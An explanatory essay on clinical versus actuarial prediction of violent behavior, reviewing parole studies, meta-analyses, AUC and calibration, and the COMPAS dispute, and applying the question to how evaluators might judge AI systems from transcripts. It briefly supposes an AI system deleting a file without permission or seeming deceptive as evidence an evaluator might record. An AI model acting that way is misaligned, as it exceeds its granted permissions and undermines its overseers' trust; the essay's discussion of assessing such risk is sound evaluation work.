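# Clinical versus Actuarial Prediction of Dangerous Behavior, in People and in AI Systems

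## Two ways of predicting dangerous behavior, and how predictions are scored

When parole boards, courts and psychiatric hospitals decide whether to release someone, they have to predict whether that person will hurt others. There are two basic ways to do this. In clinical prediction, an expert studies the case and weighs the facts in their head. In actuarial, or statistical, prediction, a fixed rule based on the outcomes of earlier cases turns facts about the person into an estimate of risk. Researchers have compared the two since the 1920s, and a 1954 book by the American psychologist Paul Meehl shaped the debate.

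*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes how Pennsylvania made parole decisions in the late 1970s. An inmate with a maximum term of two years or more came up for parole after serving half of it. Prison staff made a recommendation and a case analyst added a report. An interviewer then met the inmate, rated the risk of future crime and the potential for assault, and advised the parole board. Between October 1977 and May 1978, the board reached final decisions on 743 inmates and paroled 84.7% of them. The interviewer effectively made these decisions, since the board followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one case.

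Within a year, about a quarter of the parolees had failed, with failures ranging from technical violations to new crimes. The interviewers' ratings had almost no relation to who failed. Their highest correlation was .06, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A formula that used only the type of offense, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules had a correlation of .22. Dawes and colleagues rightly call even that very modest, but the interviewers had the same facts and predicted less accurately.

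Legal systems differ in how much they leave to the expert. In England and Wales, a judge can send an offender with a mental disorder to a secure hospital with no time limit, after hearing from psychiatrists who consider the person a risk of serious harm to others (Roychowdhury and Adshead, 2014, *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention*). Virginia's law on detaining "sexually violent predators" leaves less to the expert, because it specifies the instrument that assessors must use and the score a person must reach before the case can proceed (Skeem and Monahan, 2011, *Current Directions in Violence Risk Assessment*). In this field, an instrument is a fixed set of items with scoring rules and a way of turning the scores into a prediction.

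A company that wants to release an AI system, or a body that has to certify one, faces a similar choice. Evaluators can give the system test tasks and read the transcripts, which record all its messages, written reasoning, tool calls and results. From these they have to predict how it will act in real use. A certificate of trustworthiness could rest on experts' reading of the transcripts, or on an instrument whose predictions have been checked against later conduct. Researchers who study violence have examined the same choice in people for decades. How far their findings apply to AI systems depends largely on whether there are comparable records of how the systems behaved after they were assessed.

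### Clinical, mechanical and actuarial prediction

*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) defines the clinical method as informal thinking about the evidence, sometimes discussed with colleagues at a case conference. The opposite is mechanical prediction, which applies a fixed rule to the data, so anyone using the rule on the same data gets the same prediction. The rule can be an equation, a table, a computer program or a simple count of warning signs.

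Actuarial prediction is mechanical prediction whose rule is derived from recorded outcomes. Grove and Meehl insist on this distinction. A computer that interprets a personality test by following a psychologist's written rules is making mechanical predictions, even if nobody has compared those rules with what patients went on to do. Their oldest example, a 1928 study by the sociologist Burgess, is a borderline case. Burgess took 21 facts about each of 3,000 Illinois parolees, such as age and previous offenses, and counted how many were favorable. Grove and Meehl call this tally actuarial. But by their account expert opinion decided which facts counted as favorable, and Burgess fitted no weights to the outcomes, so on the strict definition the tally is only mechanical. The same is true of any new checklist with points, and the fact that it gives the same answer every time is not yet evidence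 that the answer is right.

Many violence risk assessors now use a third method, structured professional judgment, in which they rate a fixed list of risk factors and then use their own judgment to reach a final rating. Skeem and Monahan divide an assessment into four steps: choosing the risk factors, measuring them, combining them, and producing the final estimate. Pure clinical judgment has no rules for any of these steps. The most strictly actuarial instruments have rules for all four, so the calculated result is the final estimate. Structured professional judgment has rules for the first two. With the HCR-20, its best-known example, the assessor scores each factor 0 if absent, 1 if possibly present and 2 if definitely present, but does not have to add up the scores. According to the manual, the sum is of little use because a single factor can be enough to make someone high risk.

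Roychowdhury and Adshead describe a method in which the assessor reasons about the risk factors instead of adding them up. The assessor considers how relevant each factor is to this person and may add factors that are not on the list. The assessor then writes an explanation of how the factors might combine to produce violence, with scenarios covering who is at risk, over what period, and how serious the harm could be, and finally rates the risk as low, medium or high. Roychowdhury and Adshead prefer this method, largely on ethical grounds, because patients can take part in it and challenge it, and because it identifies things that treatment could change. They concede that it is not necessarily more reliable or valid than the alternatives.

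Other instruments have rules for three of the steps. They produce a score, but their developers recommend that a professional review it for rare but relevant circumstances that no formula could include. If the professional replaces the instrument's result with their own, this is called an override.

### Gathering information and combining it

Meehl's central distinction is between how someone gathers information and how they combine it into a prediction. The terms "clinical" and "actuarial" refer only to how the information is combined. A psychologist who looks over a set of test scores and forms an impression is combining test data clinically. A parole board that enters facts from a life history into an actuarial table is combining data actuarially, even though none of the data come from a test. The debate is therefore not about whether human observation is better than test scores, and a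 formula can include what a skilled interviewer notices.

An expert's observations can therefore be inputs to a formula, even if they are imprecise. Grove and Meehl mention a 1941 scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. One of its items was the psychiatrist's opinion on whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character in the Freudian sense. However doubtful the theory is, researchers can record that opinion and test whether it helps predict the outcome.

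A study of Hodgkin's disease by Einhorn (1972), which Dawes and colleagues summarize, shows that experts can pick out useful information and still combine it poorly. Pathologists rated biopsy slides on nine features that they thought relevant, and also gave each slide an overall severity rating. The overall ratings had very little relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the feature ratings modestly predicted survival.

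Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* excerpts a similar case from Meehl's book. Skilled readers rated several fairly complex factors from records of first interviews. A crude index of their ratings correlated .62 with the outcome in the cases used to build it, and .52 in 47 new cases. Some drop is normal, because a rule partly fits chance features of the cases it came from. Three of the same readers also predicted the outcome directly from the same material. Their predictions had no validity, and the readers did not agree with one another.

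The line between observing and combining is not always sharp. Dawes and colleagues ask whether a "gestalt" impression of a case should count as an input or is really a clinical prediction, and they acknowledge that nearly every input to a formula involves some human interpretation. This will matter for AI transcripts, where "the system deleted a file without permission" is close to an observation, but "the system seems deceptive" already combines several observations into a judgment. Either statement can go into a formula, but only checking against outcomes could show whether including it improves the predictions.

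### Counting right and wrong predictions

Comparing how well two methods predict requires a way to score their predictions, and different ways of scoring can give very different impressions of the same test.

Suppose a hospital assesses 1,000 people, of whom 100 will be violent after release. The base rate, or how often the outcome occurs in the group, is 10%. The hospital's test has a sensitivity of 70%, so it flags 70 of the 100 people who will be violent and misses 30. Its specificity is also 70%, so it clears 630 of the 900 people who will not be violent and wrongly flags the other 270.

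The test flags 340 people in total, and 70 of them will be violent. That share, 21%, is the positive predictive value. The test clears the other 660 people, of whom 630 will not be violent, so the negative predictive value is 95%. A second group of 1,000 people takes the same test, but only 10 of them will be violent, a base rate of 1%.

| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, later violent | 70 | 7 |
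| Flagged, not violent | 270 | 297 |
| Cleared, later violent | 30 | 3 |
| Cleared, not violent | 630 | 693 |
| Positive predictive value | 21% | 2.3% |
| Negative predictive value | 95% | 99.6% |

Nothing about the test has changed, yet a flag now means about a 1 in 43 chance of violence instead of about 1 in 5. The reason is that the false alarms come from the large group of harmless people, and this group has grown slightly while the violent group has shrunk to a tenth. As a formula:

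positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

A violent person has a 70% chance of being flagged and a harmless person a 30% chance, so a flag multiplies the odds that someone is violent by 70/30, or about 2.3. At a base rate of 10%, the odds start at 1 to 9 and rise to about 1 to 4. At 1%, they start at 1 to 99 and rise only to about 1 to 42.

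The high negative predictive values overstate the test's usefulness, because most people in both groups are harmless. If the hospital had cleared everyone, it would have been correct for 90% of the first group and 99% of the second. Among the people the test clears, those figures rise to 95% and 99.6%. Overall accuracy is even more misleading. In the first group, the test classifies 700 people correctly, whereas clearing everyone would classify 900 correctly but identify none of the dangerous people.

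A much better test would still raise many false alarms. Roychowdhury and Adshead give the example of a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. At a base rate of 10%, it flags 180 people out of 1,000, and half of those 180 will be violent. If the hospital flagged people by tossing a coin, only 10% of those flagged would be violent. The test does five times as well as that, so they are too harsh when they compare it to a coin toss. But their worry is still justified, because detaining all 180 would mean detaining 90 people who would have harmed nobody. They also point out that staff face publicity and inquiries after a missed case, while false alarms harm patients.

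### Ranking people and stating the right rates

Most instruments produce a range of scores, and someone has to choose a cut-off above which a person counts as high risk. A lower cut-off flags more of the people who will be violent, but also more of those who will not. Researchers therefore often report a measure that does not depend on any one cut-off, the AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who turned violent had scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

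The 1,000-person example has only two scores, flagged and cleared, so we can calculate its AUC by counting pairs. Pairing each of the 100 violent people with each of the 900 others gives 90,000 pairs. In 44,100 of them, the test flagged the violent person and cleared the other. In 37,800, it gave both the same result, and by convention each tie counts as half, which adds 18,900. The total is 63,000 out of 90,000, an AUC of 0.70. Real instruments perform at about this level. Skeem and Monahan cite a comparison of nine instruments with AUCs between .65 and .71.

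The share of flagged people who will be violent depends on the base rate, so it can't be worked out from the AUC alone. At a base rate of 1%, that share falls from 21% to 2.3%, while the AUC stays at 0.70. An AUC of 0.70 therefore does not mean that 70% of flagged people will be violent.

The AUC also depends only on the order of the scores, so an instrument can rank people well and still give the wrong rates. Suppose the manual for the hospital's test puts the risk of violence at 42% for flagged people and 9% for cleared people. In the group with the 10% base rate, the real figures are 21% and 4.5%. The manual's rates imply about 200 violent people, but there are only 100. The AUC is still 0.70, because doubling every risk leaves everyone in the same order. The manual's calibration, which is how closely predicted rates match observed ones, is poor. Weather forecasts are well calibrated.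 Skeem and Monahan note that when American meteorologists give a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Good calibration is not enough by itself, because a manual that gave all 1,000 people a risk of 10% would be right on average but would not help the hospital decide whom to release.

Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, give a real medical example of the difference. They compare two models for predicting heart disease and stroke over ten years, which British researchers tested on 2 million patients. The AUCs were nearly identical, 0.771 for the first model and 0.776 for the second, but the second overestimated risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, the first model would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and the second would select 206, almost twice as many.

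Calibration often fails when an instrument moves to a new setting. If the hospital's manual correctly lists a 21% risk for flagged people and a clinic with a base rate of 1% adopts it, the stated risk will be about nine times too high. The difference in base rates does not always predict the direction of the error. Van Calster and colleagues also describe a model for coronary artery disease developed on patients of whom 31% had the disease. When researchers in Innsbruck tested it on patients of whom 44% had the disease, the predicted risks were still too high. The only way to check calibration in a new setting is external validation, which means testing the finished instrument on new cases, preferably by people who did not build it.

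Such a test takes many cases. Van Calster and colleagues mention a suggested minimum of 200 people with the outcome and 200 without for comparing predicted and observed rates closely across the whole range of risk. Finding 200 violent people requires following about 2,000 people at a base rate of 10%, and about 20,000 at 1%. Research on violence has mostly skipped this check. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, a 2023 review, covers 50 studies of people discharged from forensic hospitals, and 41 of those studies reported only the AUC. The AUC measures how well an instrument ranks people by risk, so it doesn't show whether 20% of the people given a 20% risk were later violent.

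## Studies in which experts and formulas judged the same cases

The most direct way to compare an expert with a formula is to have both predict the same cases and count how often each is right. The earliest such comparison that Meehl found is Burgess's 1928 study of Illinois parolees. Burgess counted how many of 21 favorable factors each man had. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that one of the 68 men with 16 or more factors committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men who had fewer than five.

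Two prison psychiatrists had also classified the men as likely to violate parole, unlikely to violate it, or doubtful. Burgess compared their predictions with the tally's in 1,000 cases. Recht's paper and Meehl's 1954 book, which Pollock excerpts, give the same figures for the psychiatrists but different figures for the tally.

| | Right when predicting success | Right when predicting failure |
|---|---|---|
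| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Tally, according to Meehl | 76% | 69% |
| Tally, according to Recht | 86% | 51% |

In Meehl's figures, the psychiatrists were slightly more accurate than the tally when they predicted success and clearly less accurate when they predicted failure. In Recht's figures, the tally did at least as well as each psychiatrist for both kinds of prediction. The figures may differ because they use different cut-offs. Recht describes a rule that predicted success for anyone with ten or more favorable factors. With a lower cut-off, the tally would predict failure only for the men with the fewest favorable factors, so its predictions of failure would be right more often and its predictions of success less often. Meehl's figures differ from Recht's in this way.

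Each method had an advantage in this comparison. The psychiatrists could skip doubtful cases, and Meehl could not tell how many they had skipped, while the tally gave a prediction for every man. Meehl thought this made it safe to favor the tally. But Burgess applied the tally to men whose outcomes he already had, so he was not forecasting anything.

### What Meehl's review claimed

By 1954 Meehl had found 16 to 20 studies that compared the two methods, depending on how strictly he chose them. In all but one, the actuarial predictions were about as good as the clinicians' or better. The exception was a 1953 study by Hovey and Stauffacher, but McNemar pointed out in 1955 that its statistics were inflated and that it should have counted as a tie.

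Many of the other results were also close to ties. In 1939 Sarbin had counselors at the University of Minnesota predict the first-term grades of 162 new students. A clerk also made predictions by putting two numbers, high school rank and an aptitude test score, into an equation derived from an earlier group of students. The counselors had both numbers, several more tests, an eight-page form, another interviewer's notes and an interview of their own. Among the men, the counselors' predictions correlated .35 with the grades and the clerk's .45. Among the women, the correlations were .69 and .70. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the extra information did not measurably improve the counselors' predictions over the clerk's.

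Two other college studies compared each expert separately with a formula. At Harvard in 1936, Chauncey had three members of the freshman dean's office predict the grades of 100 students. The formula was more accurate than two of them and less accurate than the third, and all four sets of predictions had correlations in the .60s with the students' actual grades. Melton compared 14 counselors with an equation on 543 students. The equation was more accurate than 11 of the counselors, and the other three were more accurate than the equation by margins that could have been due to chance.

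Meehl drew a limited conclusion from these studies. He thought the evidence did not yet support the stronger general claim that Sarbin had already made for statistical prediction. Nearly all the studies were about predicting success in training or school, return to crime, or recovery from a major psychosis. Meehl also knew little about how skilled the clinicians were. He knew one only as a Bavarian physician, and researchers had scored clinicians separately in only five studies. Some researchers had tested their equations on the same cases they had used to build them, which makes an equation look more accurate than it is. But in eight of the fifteen studies with several variables, the researchers had set the weights by judgment or by other inferior methods, which makes a formula less accurate than it could be.

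### The meta-analyses

Later meta-analyses statistically combined the results of many such comparisons. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) covered 136 studies of human health and behavior. Depending on the analysis, mechanical prediction was substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinical prediction in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. The pattern held across different kinds of judges and levels of experience. Clinicians did worse relative to mechanical prediction when the information included a clinical interview.

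Grove and colleagues found that mechanical prediction was, on average, about 10% more accurate than expert judgment. If experts are right in 60 of 100 cases, that could mean a formula is right in 70 (ten percentage points more) or in 66 (a tenth more). The average describes few individual studies well, because the two methods nearly tied in many studies and the formula was clearly ahead in many others. Recht notes that when mechanical predictions were better, they were often far better.

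Overall accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes a method avoids. The hospital test in the earlier example classified 700 of 1,000 people correctly and flagged 70 of the 100 who would be violent. Suppose a second method flags the same 70 people but wrongly flags 170 harmless people instead of 270. It classifies 800 people correctly, and the share of flagged people who will be violent rises from 21% to 29%, but it misses the same 30 violent people.

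In 2006, Ægisdóttir and colleagues published another large meta-analysis, which covered 67 studies and was limited to statistical methods. Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment* reports that statistical prediction was 13% more accurate than clinical prediction overall and 17% more accurate for violent or criminal behavior. Recht counts 48 predictions in the meta-analysis, of which 52% favored the statistical method, 10% favored the clinicians and 38% showed little difference.

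These two meta-analyses mixed very different kinds of judgment. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) covered only hiring and university admissions, with 25 samples from 17 studies. With one partial exception, the formula never used information that the experts lacked, and in many cases the experts had more. The table gives the average correlation between the predictions and each outcome.

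| Outcome | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
| Career advancement | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in training | .31 | .16 |
| College grades | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic measures | .47 | .46 |

The correlation between predicted and actual job performance was more than 50% higher when a formula made the prediction than when experts did, but this does not mean 50% more good hires. Kuncel and colleagues estimate that an employer who hires three in ten applicants loses about a quarter of the selection process's improvement in the rate of acceptable hires by leaving the last step to judgment.

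Researchers had fitted the weights of some formulas to the same people whose outcomes the formulas then predicted, which gave those formulas the advantage that worried Meehl. In one sample of only 35 people, the fitted formula's predictions had an implausibly high correlation of .78 with job performance. Kuncel and colleagues therefore estimated how the formulas would do on new applicants. Under the strictest correction, the formulas' advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, but the experts did not predict any of the five better than the formulas.

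Eight of the 25 samples largely avoid this problem because their formulas gave every score equal weight. In all eight, the formula's correlation with the outcome was higher than the experts', by .07 to .17. This is useful for AI systems, where there are still few recorded outcomes from which to derive weights. Evaluators could build an equal-weight rule without any outcomes, although they would need outcomes to test it.

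### Cases in which the experts won

The experts had the higher correlation in only one of the 25 samples, from a 1964 study by Robertson and Hall. Faculty ratings of 38 students correlated .74 with an academic outcome, compared with .54 for the formula. With so few students, a gap of that size can easily arise by chance.

In eight of the 136 studies, clinicians clearly predicted better than the formula. Grove and Meehl looked for what set these eight apart, but no type of prediction or clinician stood out. Their best explanation was a mixture of chance and the clinicians usually having more data than the formula.

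Experts have done better against formulas in medicine. *Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit* (2006) combined 12 observational studies in which physicians and scoring systems predicted which patients would die, using information from the first 24 hours after admission. It compared them by diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a patient who died had been predicted to die, divided by the same odds for a patient who survived. The physicians' ratio was 1.92 times that of the scoring systems, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Both methods were only moderately accurate.

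A physician at the bedside can see things that a scoring system never receives, so the result does not show that physicians combine the same facts better. A physician who expects a patient to die may also limit treatment, which makes the prediction more likely to come true. A broader medical review, *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, found 41 studies that directly compared clinicians with prediction models. Clinicians often ranked patients by risk as well as the models did, and sometimes better. But 39 of the 41 studies had a high risk of bias, meaning that flaws in their methods could have distorted the results.

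### Violence and reoffending

Few of the studies in the broad meta-analyses concerned violence or crime. In *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*, Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021) examined the evidence on offending and found nine systematic reviews that had compared structured methods with unstructured judgment, in which clinicians don't use even a fixed list of risk factors. Six of the reviews concluded which was better, and all six favored the structured methods. Two of these, by Grove's and Ægisdóttir's teams, added that the difference was smaller or less consistent than people often believed. Ægisdóttir and colleagues described the evidence as "not overwhelming" and found that the gap narrowed when clinicians knew the base rate.

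Comparing unstructured judgment with the instruments assessors use in practice was not the main purpose of any of the nine reviews. Six were meta-analyses, and only two of those covered such instruments. Both made the comparison indirectly, by pooling studies of clinicians and studies of instruments that often involved different people. If the clinicians had harder cases, the instruments would look better for that reason alone.

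Viljoen and colleagues then examined the 46 original studies of unstructured judgment behind the reviews. Two-thirds dated from the 1980s or earlier. Only 12 compared clinicians with a risk assessment instrument on the same people, and these generally did not test whether the difference could be due to chance. Researchers recorded assessors' risk judgments in 15 studies and inferred them from legal decisions in 19, for example by assuming that staff considered anyone they recommended for release to be low risk. But staff can recommend release for other reasons, such as time already served.

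The studies also compared judgments made under different conditions. In most of them, professionals made the unstructured judgments in their ordinary jobs, whereas researchers made all the structured ratings. Ten studies compared judgment with a statistical model that researchers had built for the purpose, and in nine of them nobody had tested the model on a new sample. Viljoen and colleagues rated 41 of the 46 studies as having a high risk of bias.

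These results don't show that the clinicians were as good as the instruments. The pooled AUCs for unstructured judgment were mostly in the range that Viljoen and colleagues call small, from .56 to just under .64, so clinicians did somewhat better than guessing. But the field had adopted hundreds of instruments based largely on a comparison between instruments and clinicians that few researchers had made properly.

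In response, the same group carried out a meta-analysis limited to direct comparisons, with methods registered in advance. Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, found 31 studies that met their criteria, with 169 effect sizes from 45,673 risk judgments. Total scores on the instruments predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unstructured judgment did. The result held after the researchers accounted for risk of bias, and it did not depend on the population, the assessment setting or how the studies measured offending.

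This evidence is much better than that in the earlier reviews, because differences between separate groups of people cannot explain the result. The result confirms the direction Meehl's followers had assumed. With so many judgments, though, even a modest difference can be statistically significant. In 2011, the American Psychological Association told the US Supreme Court that structured tools had a "modest" advantage.

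### Summed scores and final ratings

The 2025 meta-analysis used the instruments' total scores. In structured professional judgment, however, assessors use their own judgment to decide the final rating. Researchers can therefore compare two predictions based on the same item scores: the total and the assessor's rating.

Guy's 2008 meta-analysis of 113 studies of these tools found, according to Palo Alto University, that they predicted about as well as actuarial instruments, particularly when researchers used the final ratings instead of the summed scores. This suggests that the final step of judgment at least does not make predictions worse. Palo Alto University's *When Assessing Sexual Violence, Guided Clinical Decision Making Can Outperform Algorithms* uses a study by Vargen, Jackson and Hart as its example. Research assistants in that study read people's files and rated their risk of sexual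 violence with a structured guide and two actuarial tools.

Hanson and Morton-Bourgon's 2009 meta-analysis of sexual offending, one of the nine reviews, found however that actuarial instruments improved on unstructured judgment by more than structured professional judgment did. They also noted that few studies had compared the two approaches directly. *Assessing Youth Who Sexually Offended* treats the apparent advantage of final ratings as tentative for the same reason. Researchers are partly responsible for the shortage. Chevalier (2017) observes in *The association between structured professional judgment measure total scores* that studies of structured professional judgment tools often leave out the final rating, even though it is the part that assessors use in practice.

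The evidence therefore does not show whether the sum or the final rating predicts better. Even if final ratings predict as well as the sums, that would not support unaided judgment, because assessors make these ratings after working through a list of factors that research has linked to violence. Einhorn's study of pathologists also showed that working through a list does not guarantee a good final rating.

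### COMPAS and untrained readers

A 2018 experiment by Dressel and Farid also seemed to weaken the case for the instruments. It tested COMPAS, a commercial instrument that American courts use to assess the risk of reoffending and that *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* places in the actuarial tradition. Dressel and Farid recruited people with no special training through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and showed them descriptions of real defendants. The participants' predictions were about as accurate as those of COMPAS.

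The participants had a great advantage over working clinicians. As Viljoen and colleagues explain, each participant made 50 predictions and learned after every one whether it was right, so they could adjust. A psychiatrist who assesses a prisoner may wait years for that information and often never gets it. In a new study in 2020, Lin and colleagues found that risk assessment tools significantly outperformed participants who received no feedback. The tools also did better when the case descriptions included more risk factors, as a real file would.

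The two experiments are weak evidence against formulas in general, but they are a reason to compare a complicated instrument with a cheap one before paying for it. They also suggest that experts do poorly partly because they seldom find out what happened. Evaluators of AI systems could get that feedback if someone recorded how the systems later behaved.

COMPAS is better known for a dispute about its errors. In 2016 ProPublica reported that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly rated Black defendants as higher risk about twice as often as white defendants. COMPAS's developer replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Both statements can be true when recorded reoffending is more common in one group, as it was among the Black defendants. Suppose that 60% of flagged people and 20% of cleared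 people reoffend in both groups. In a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 50%, the instrument must then flag 750 people, including 300 of the 500 who will not reoffend, or 60% of them. In a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 30%, it must flag 250 people, including 100 of the 700 who will not reoffend, or 14%. People who will not reoffend are therefore about four times as likely to be flagged in the first group, even though flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both. Unless an instrument predicts perfectly, no choice of cut-offs can equalize all of these rates while the base rates differ, so someone has to decide which kind of equality matters most.

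### Limits of these comparisons

All these studies test predictions with a short list of possible outcomes, such as whether a parolee reoffends. Recht points out that Meehl confined his argument to such predictions and considered clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended questions. Comparing hit rates or AUCs does not show whether experts or formulas are better at identifying whom a patient might attack or what would prevent the attack.

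A method can also predict better than the alternative and still predict poorly. The parole formula in Pennsylvania easily beat the interviewers, but with a correlation of only .22. *Evidence-based sentencing and scientific evidence* warns that it is too optimistic simply to say that modern instruments predict better than clinicians. It notes that clinicians lost their credibility in the 1970s and 1980s largely because of their false alarms, and even a better instrument raises many false alarms when violence is rare.

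Researchers can score only the predictions whose outcomes they can observe. If a board keeps a man in prison because a psychiatrist considers him dangerous, nobody learns whether he would have offended if released. The comparison covers only the people someone thought safe enough to release, and a method may be more or less accurate for them than for everyone it assesses. This was a fairly small problem in Pennsylvania, because the board paroled almost 85% of the inmates. It is much larger where most of the people experts call dangerous stay locked up.

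Above all, the design needs cases with recorded outcomes. Burgess could look up which of the Illinois parolees had gone back to crime. To run the same comparison on AI systems, researchers would need a large set of transcripts, predictions from both experts and a fixed rule based on those transcripts, and a record of what each system later did in use.

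## Why a formula tends to match or beat an expert, and when it should not

In most of these comparisons the experts had every fact that went into the formula, and often more. When they predicted less accurately, they must have lost accuracy while turning the facts into a prediction. The lens model, an equation that psychologists developed in the 1960s, splits that loss into parts. It starts from the cues, which are the recorded facts about each case, and has three main quantities, all of them correlations:

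- Predictability is how closely the outcome follows the best possible weighted sum of the cues.
- Knowledge is how closely the expert's own weighting of the cues agrees with the best weighting.
- Consistency is how closely the expert's actual predictions follow the expert's own weighting.

The expert's accuracy is then:

accuracy = predictability × knowledge × consistency + C × √(1 − predictability²) × √(1 − consistency²)

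The term with C represents any accuracy that a weighted sum misses, such as accuracy gained by spotting unusual combinations of facts. C is the correlation between the part of the predictions that the expert's weighting does not explain and the part of the outcomes that the best weighting does not explain. Dawes and colleagues report that researchers have consistently found no relation between the unexplained part of experts' judgments and accuracy. C is therefore about zero, and the term can be ignored.

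Suppose the predictability is 0.6, the expert's knowledge 0.9 and the expert's consistency 0.7. The accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 0.38. If a clerk applied the expert's weights without error, the consistency would be 1 and the accuracy 0.54. The best formula would reach 0.6. The expert loses 0.06 through imperfect weights and 0.16 through applying them inconsistently. To make up for the inconsistency by intuition alone, the expert would need a C of about 0.28.

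Goldberg tested this in 1970, in a study that Kahneman and Klein describe in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). He had 29 clinicians judge from personality test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he built a formula that reproduced the clinician's judgments as closely as possible. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were modeled on. Each formula used only the clinician's own weighting of the scores, but it always gave the same answer for the same scores.

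Grove and Meehl add that 15 studies have repeated the result, though the gain is usually small. A small gain would fit experts who are more consistent than the one in the example. At a consistency of 0.9, that expert's accuracy would be 0.49, only 0.05 below the formula's.

### Why rough weights are good enough

In 1974 Dawes and Corrigan showed that formulas with randomly chosen weights did as well as formulas with weights taken from clinicians' judgments, provided that each cue counted in the right direction. The clinicians' skill at weighting cues may therefore have contributed little to the accuracy of Goldberg's formulas. Grove and Meehl did not know whether Goldberg's formulas would have beaten a formula with equal weights.

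The arithmetic explains why rough weights work. The accuracy of any weighted sum equals the accuracy of the best sum multiplied by the correlation between the two. Suppose the best formula for reoffending gives past convictions twice the weight of prison-rule violations, with both on the same scale, and has an accuracy of 0.6. If the two cues are unrelated, an equal-weight formula correlates 0.95 with the best one, so its accuracy is 0.57. If the cues correlate 0.5 with each other, the correlation between the formulas rises to 0.98 and the equal-weight formula's accuracy to 0.59. Related cues are common, because convictions and rule violations can both come from poor impulse control. Counting a cue in the wrong direction lowers accuracy far more. If the equal-weight formula treated rule violations as a sign of lower risk and the cues were unrelated, its accuracy would fall to 0.19.

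Equal weights also avoid fitting chance patterns in a small sample. But fitting the weights is worthwhile when many outcomes have been recorded. In the meta-analysis of 136 studies, weighted formulas did better than simple sums.

A formula can beat experts even when its weights are rough. Wittman developed the 1941 scale for predicting response to electroshock therapy, and weighted its 30 items by judgment after reading earlier studies. Among the 56 patients who went into remission, the scale predicted the outcome correctly for 90% and the psychiatrists for 52%. Among the 139 who did not improve, the figures were 85% and 49%.

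### Recht's argument that the contest is rigged

Recht offers a more radical explanation, that the rules of the comparison determine its result in advance. Suppose an expert and a formula both predict a yes-or-no outcome from the same coded data on each person. An agreed rule scores each prediction, and the better average score wins.

Under these rules, people with identical data must get identical predictions, because nothing in the data tells them apart. We can therefore sort everyone into groups with the same data. If a share q of a group has the outcome and everyone in the group gets the prediction p, the group's average score is:

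q × (score for p if the outcome occurs) + (1 − q) × (score for p if it does not)

The overall average is the mean of these group averages, weighted by group size. A group's prediction affects only its own average, so the best strategy is to choose the best p for each group separately. The best p depends only on q and the scoring rule.

One scoring rule, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the person reoffends and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. In a group where 30% of people reoffend, a prediction of 0.3 scores 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21. A prediction of 0.5 scores 0.25, and a prediction of 0 scores 0.30. The group's actual rate always gives the best score. Under a rule that only counts right and wrong answers, the best strategy is to predict that nobody in the group will reoffend, which is right 70% of the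 time. An expert who picked out three in ten of them as future offenders, with nothing in the data to guide the choice, would be right only 58% of the time on average.

Nobody knows a group's future rate, but the rate among past cases is a reasonable estimate as long as the new cases resemble them. Recht concludes that statistical rules are more accurate than clinical intuition "almost by definition". He calls this metrical determinism, meaning that the choice of metric determines the best method.

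The argument proves that nobody can beat the true group rates on average, but real formulas only approximate those rates, so it explains less of Meehl's result than it seems to. Burgess's 21 yes-or-no facts allow about two million combinations, and he had only 3,000 parolees, so he could not have measured the rate for each combination. His tally was a crude substitute for those rates, and an experienced psychiatrist could in principle have come closer to them.

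The proof also assumes that the expert and the formula have the same data. An expert with extra facts could in principle predict at least as well as the best formula that lacks them, but such experts have seldom beaten the formula. The lens model helps explain this result, since an expert's inconsistency can lower accuracy more than the extra facts raise it.

Recht's argument is more useful for showing what comparisons between formulas and experts leave out, such as benefits to the person that a doctor or judge may care about but nobody scores. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) draws a similar distinction in medicine. Even if formulas predict illness better than doctors do, patients do not necessarily fare better when doctors must follow guidelines than when they use their own judgment. Someone building a formula to predict dangerous behavior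 in AI systems would likewise have to decide which outcomes count, and how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed danger, before anyone could call the formula the best.

### Broken legs

Meehl himself gave the best-known example of when to ignore a formula. In Grove and Meehl's version, a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the movies on Friday night. A researcher then learns that the professor broke a leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast, so the sensible prediction is now that the professor will stay home.

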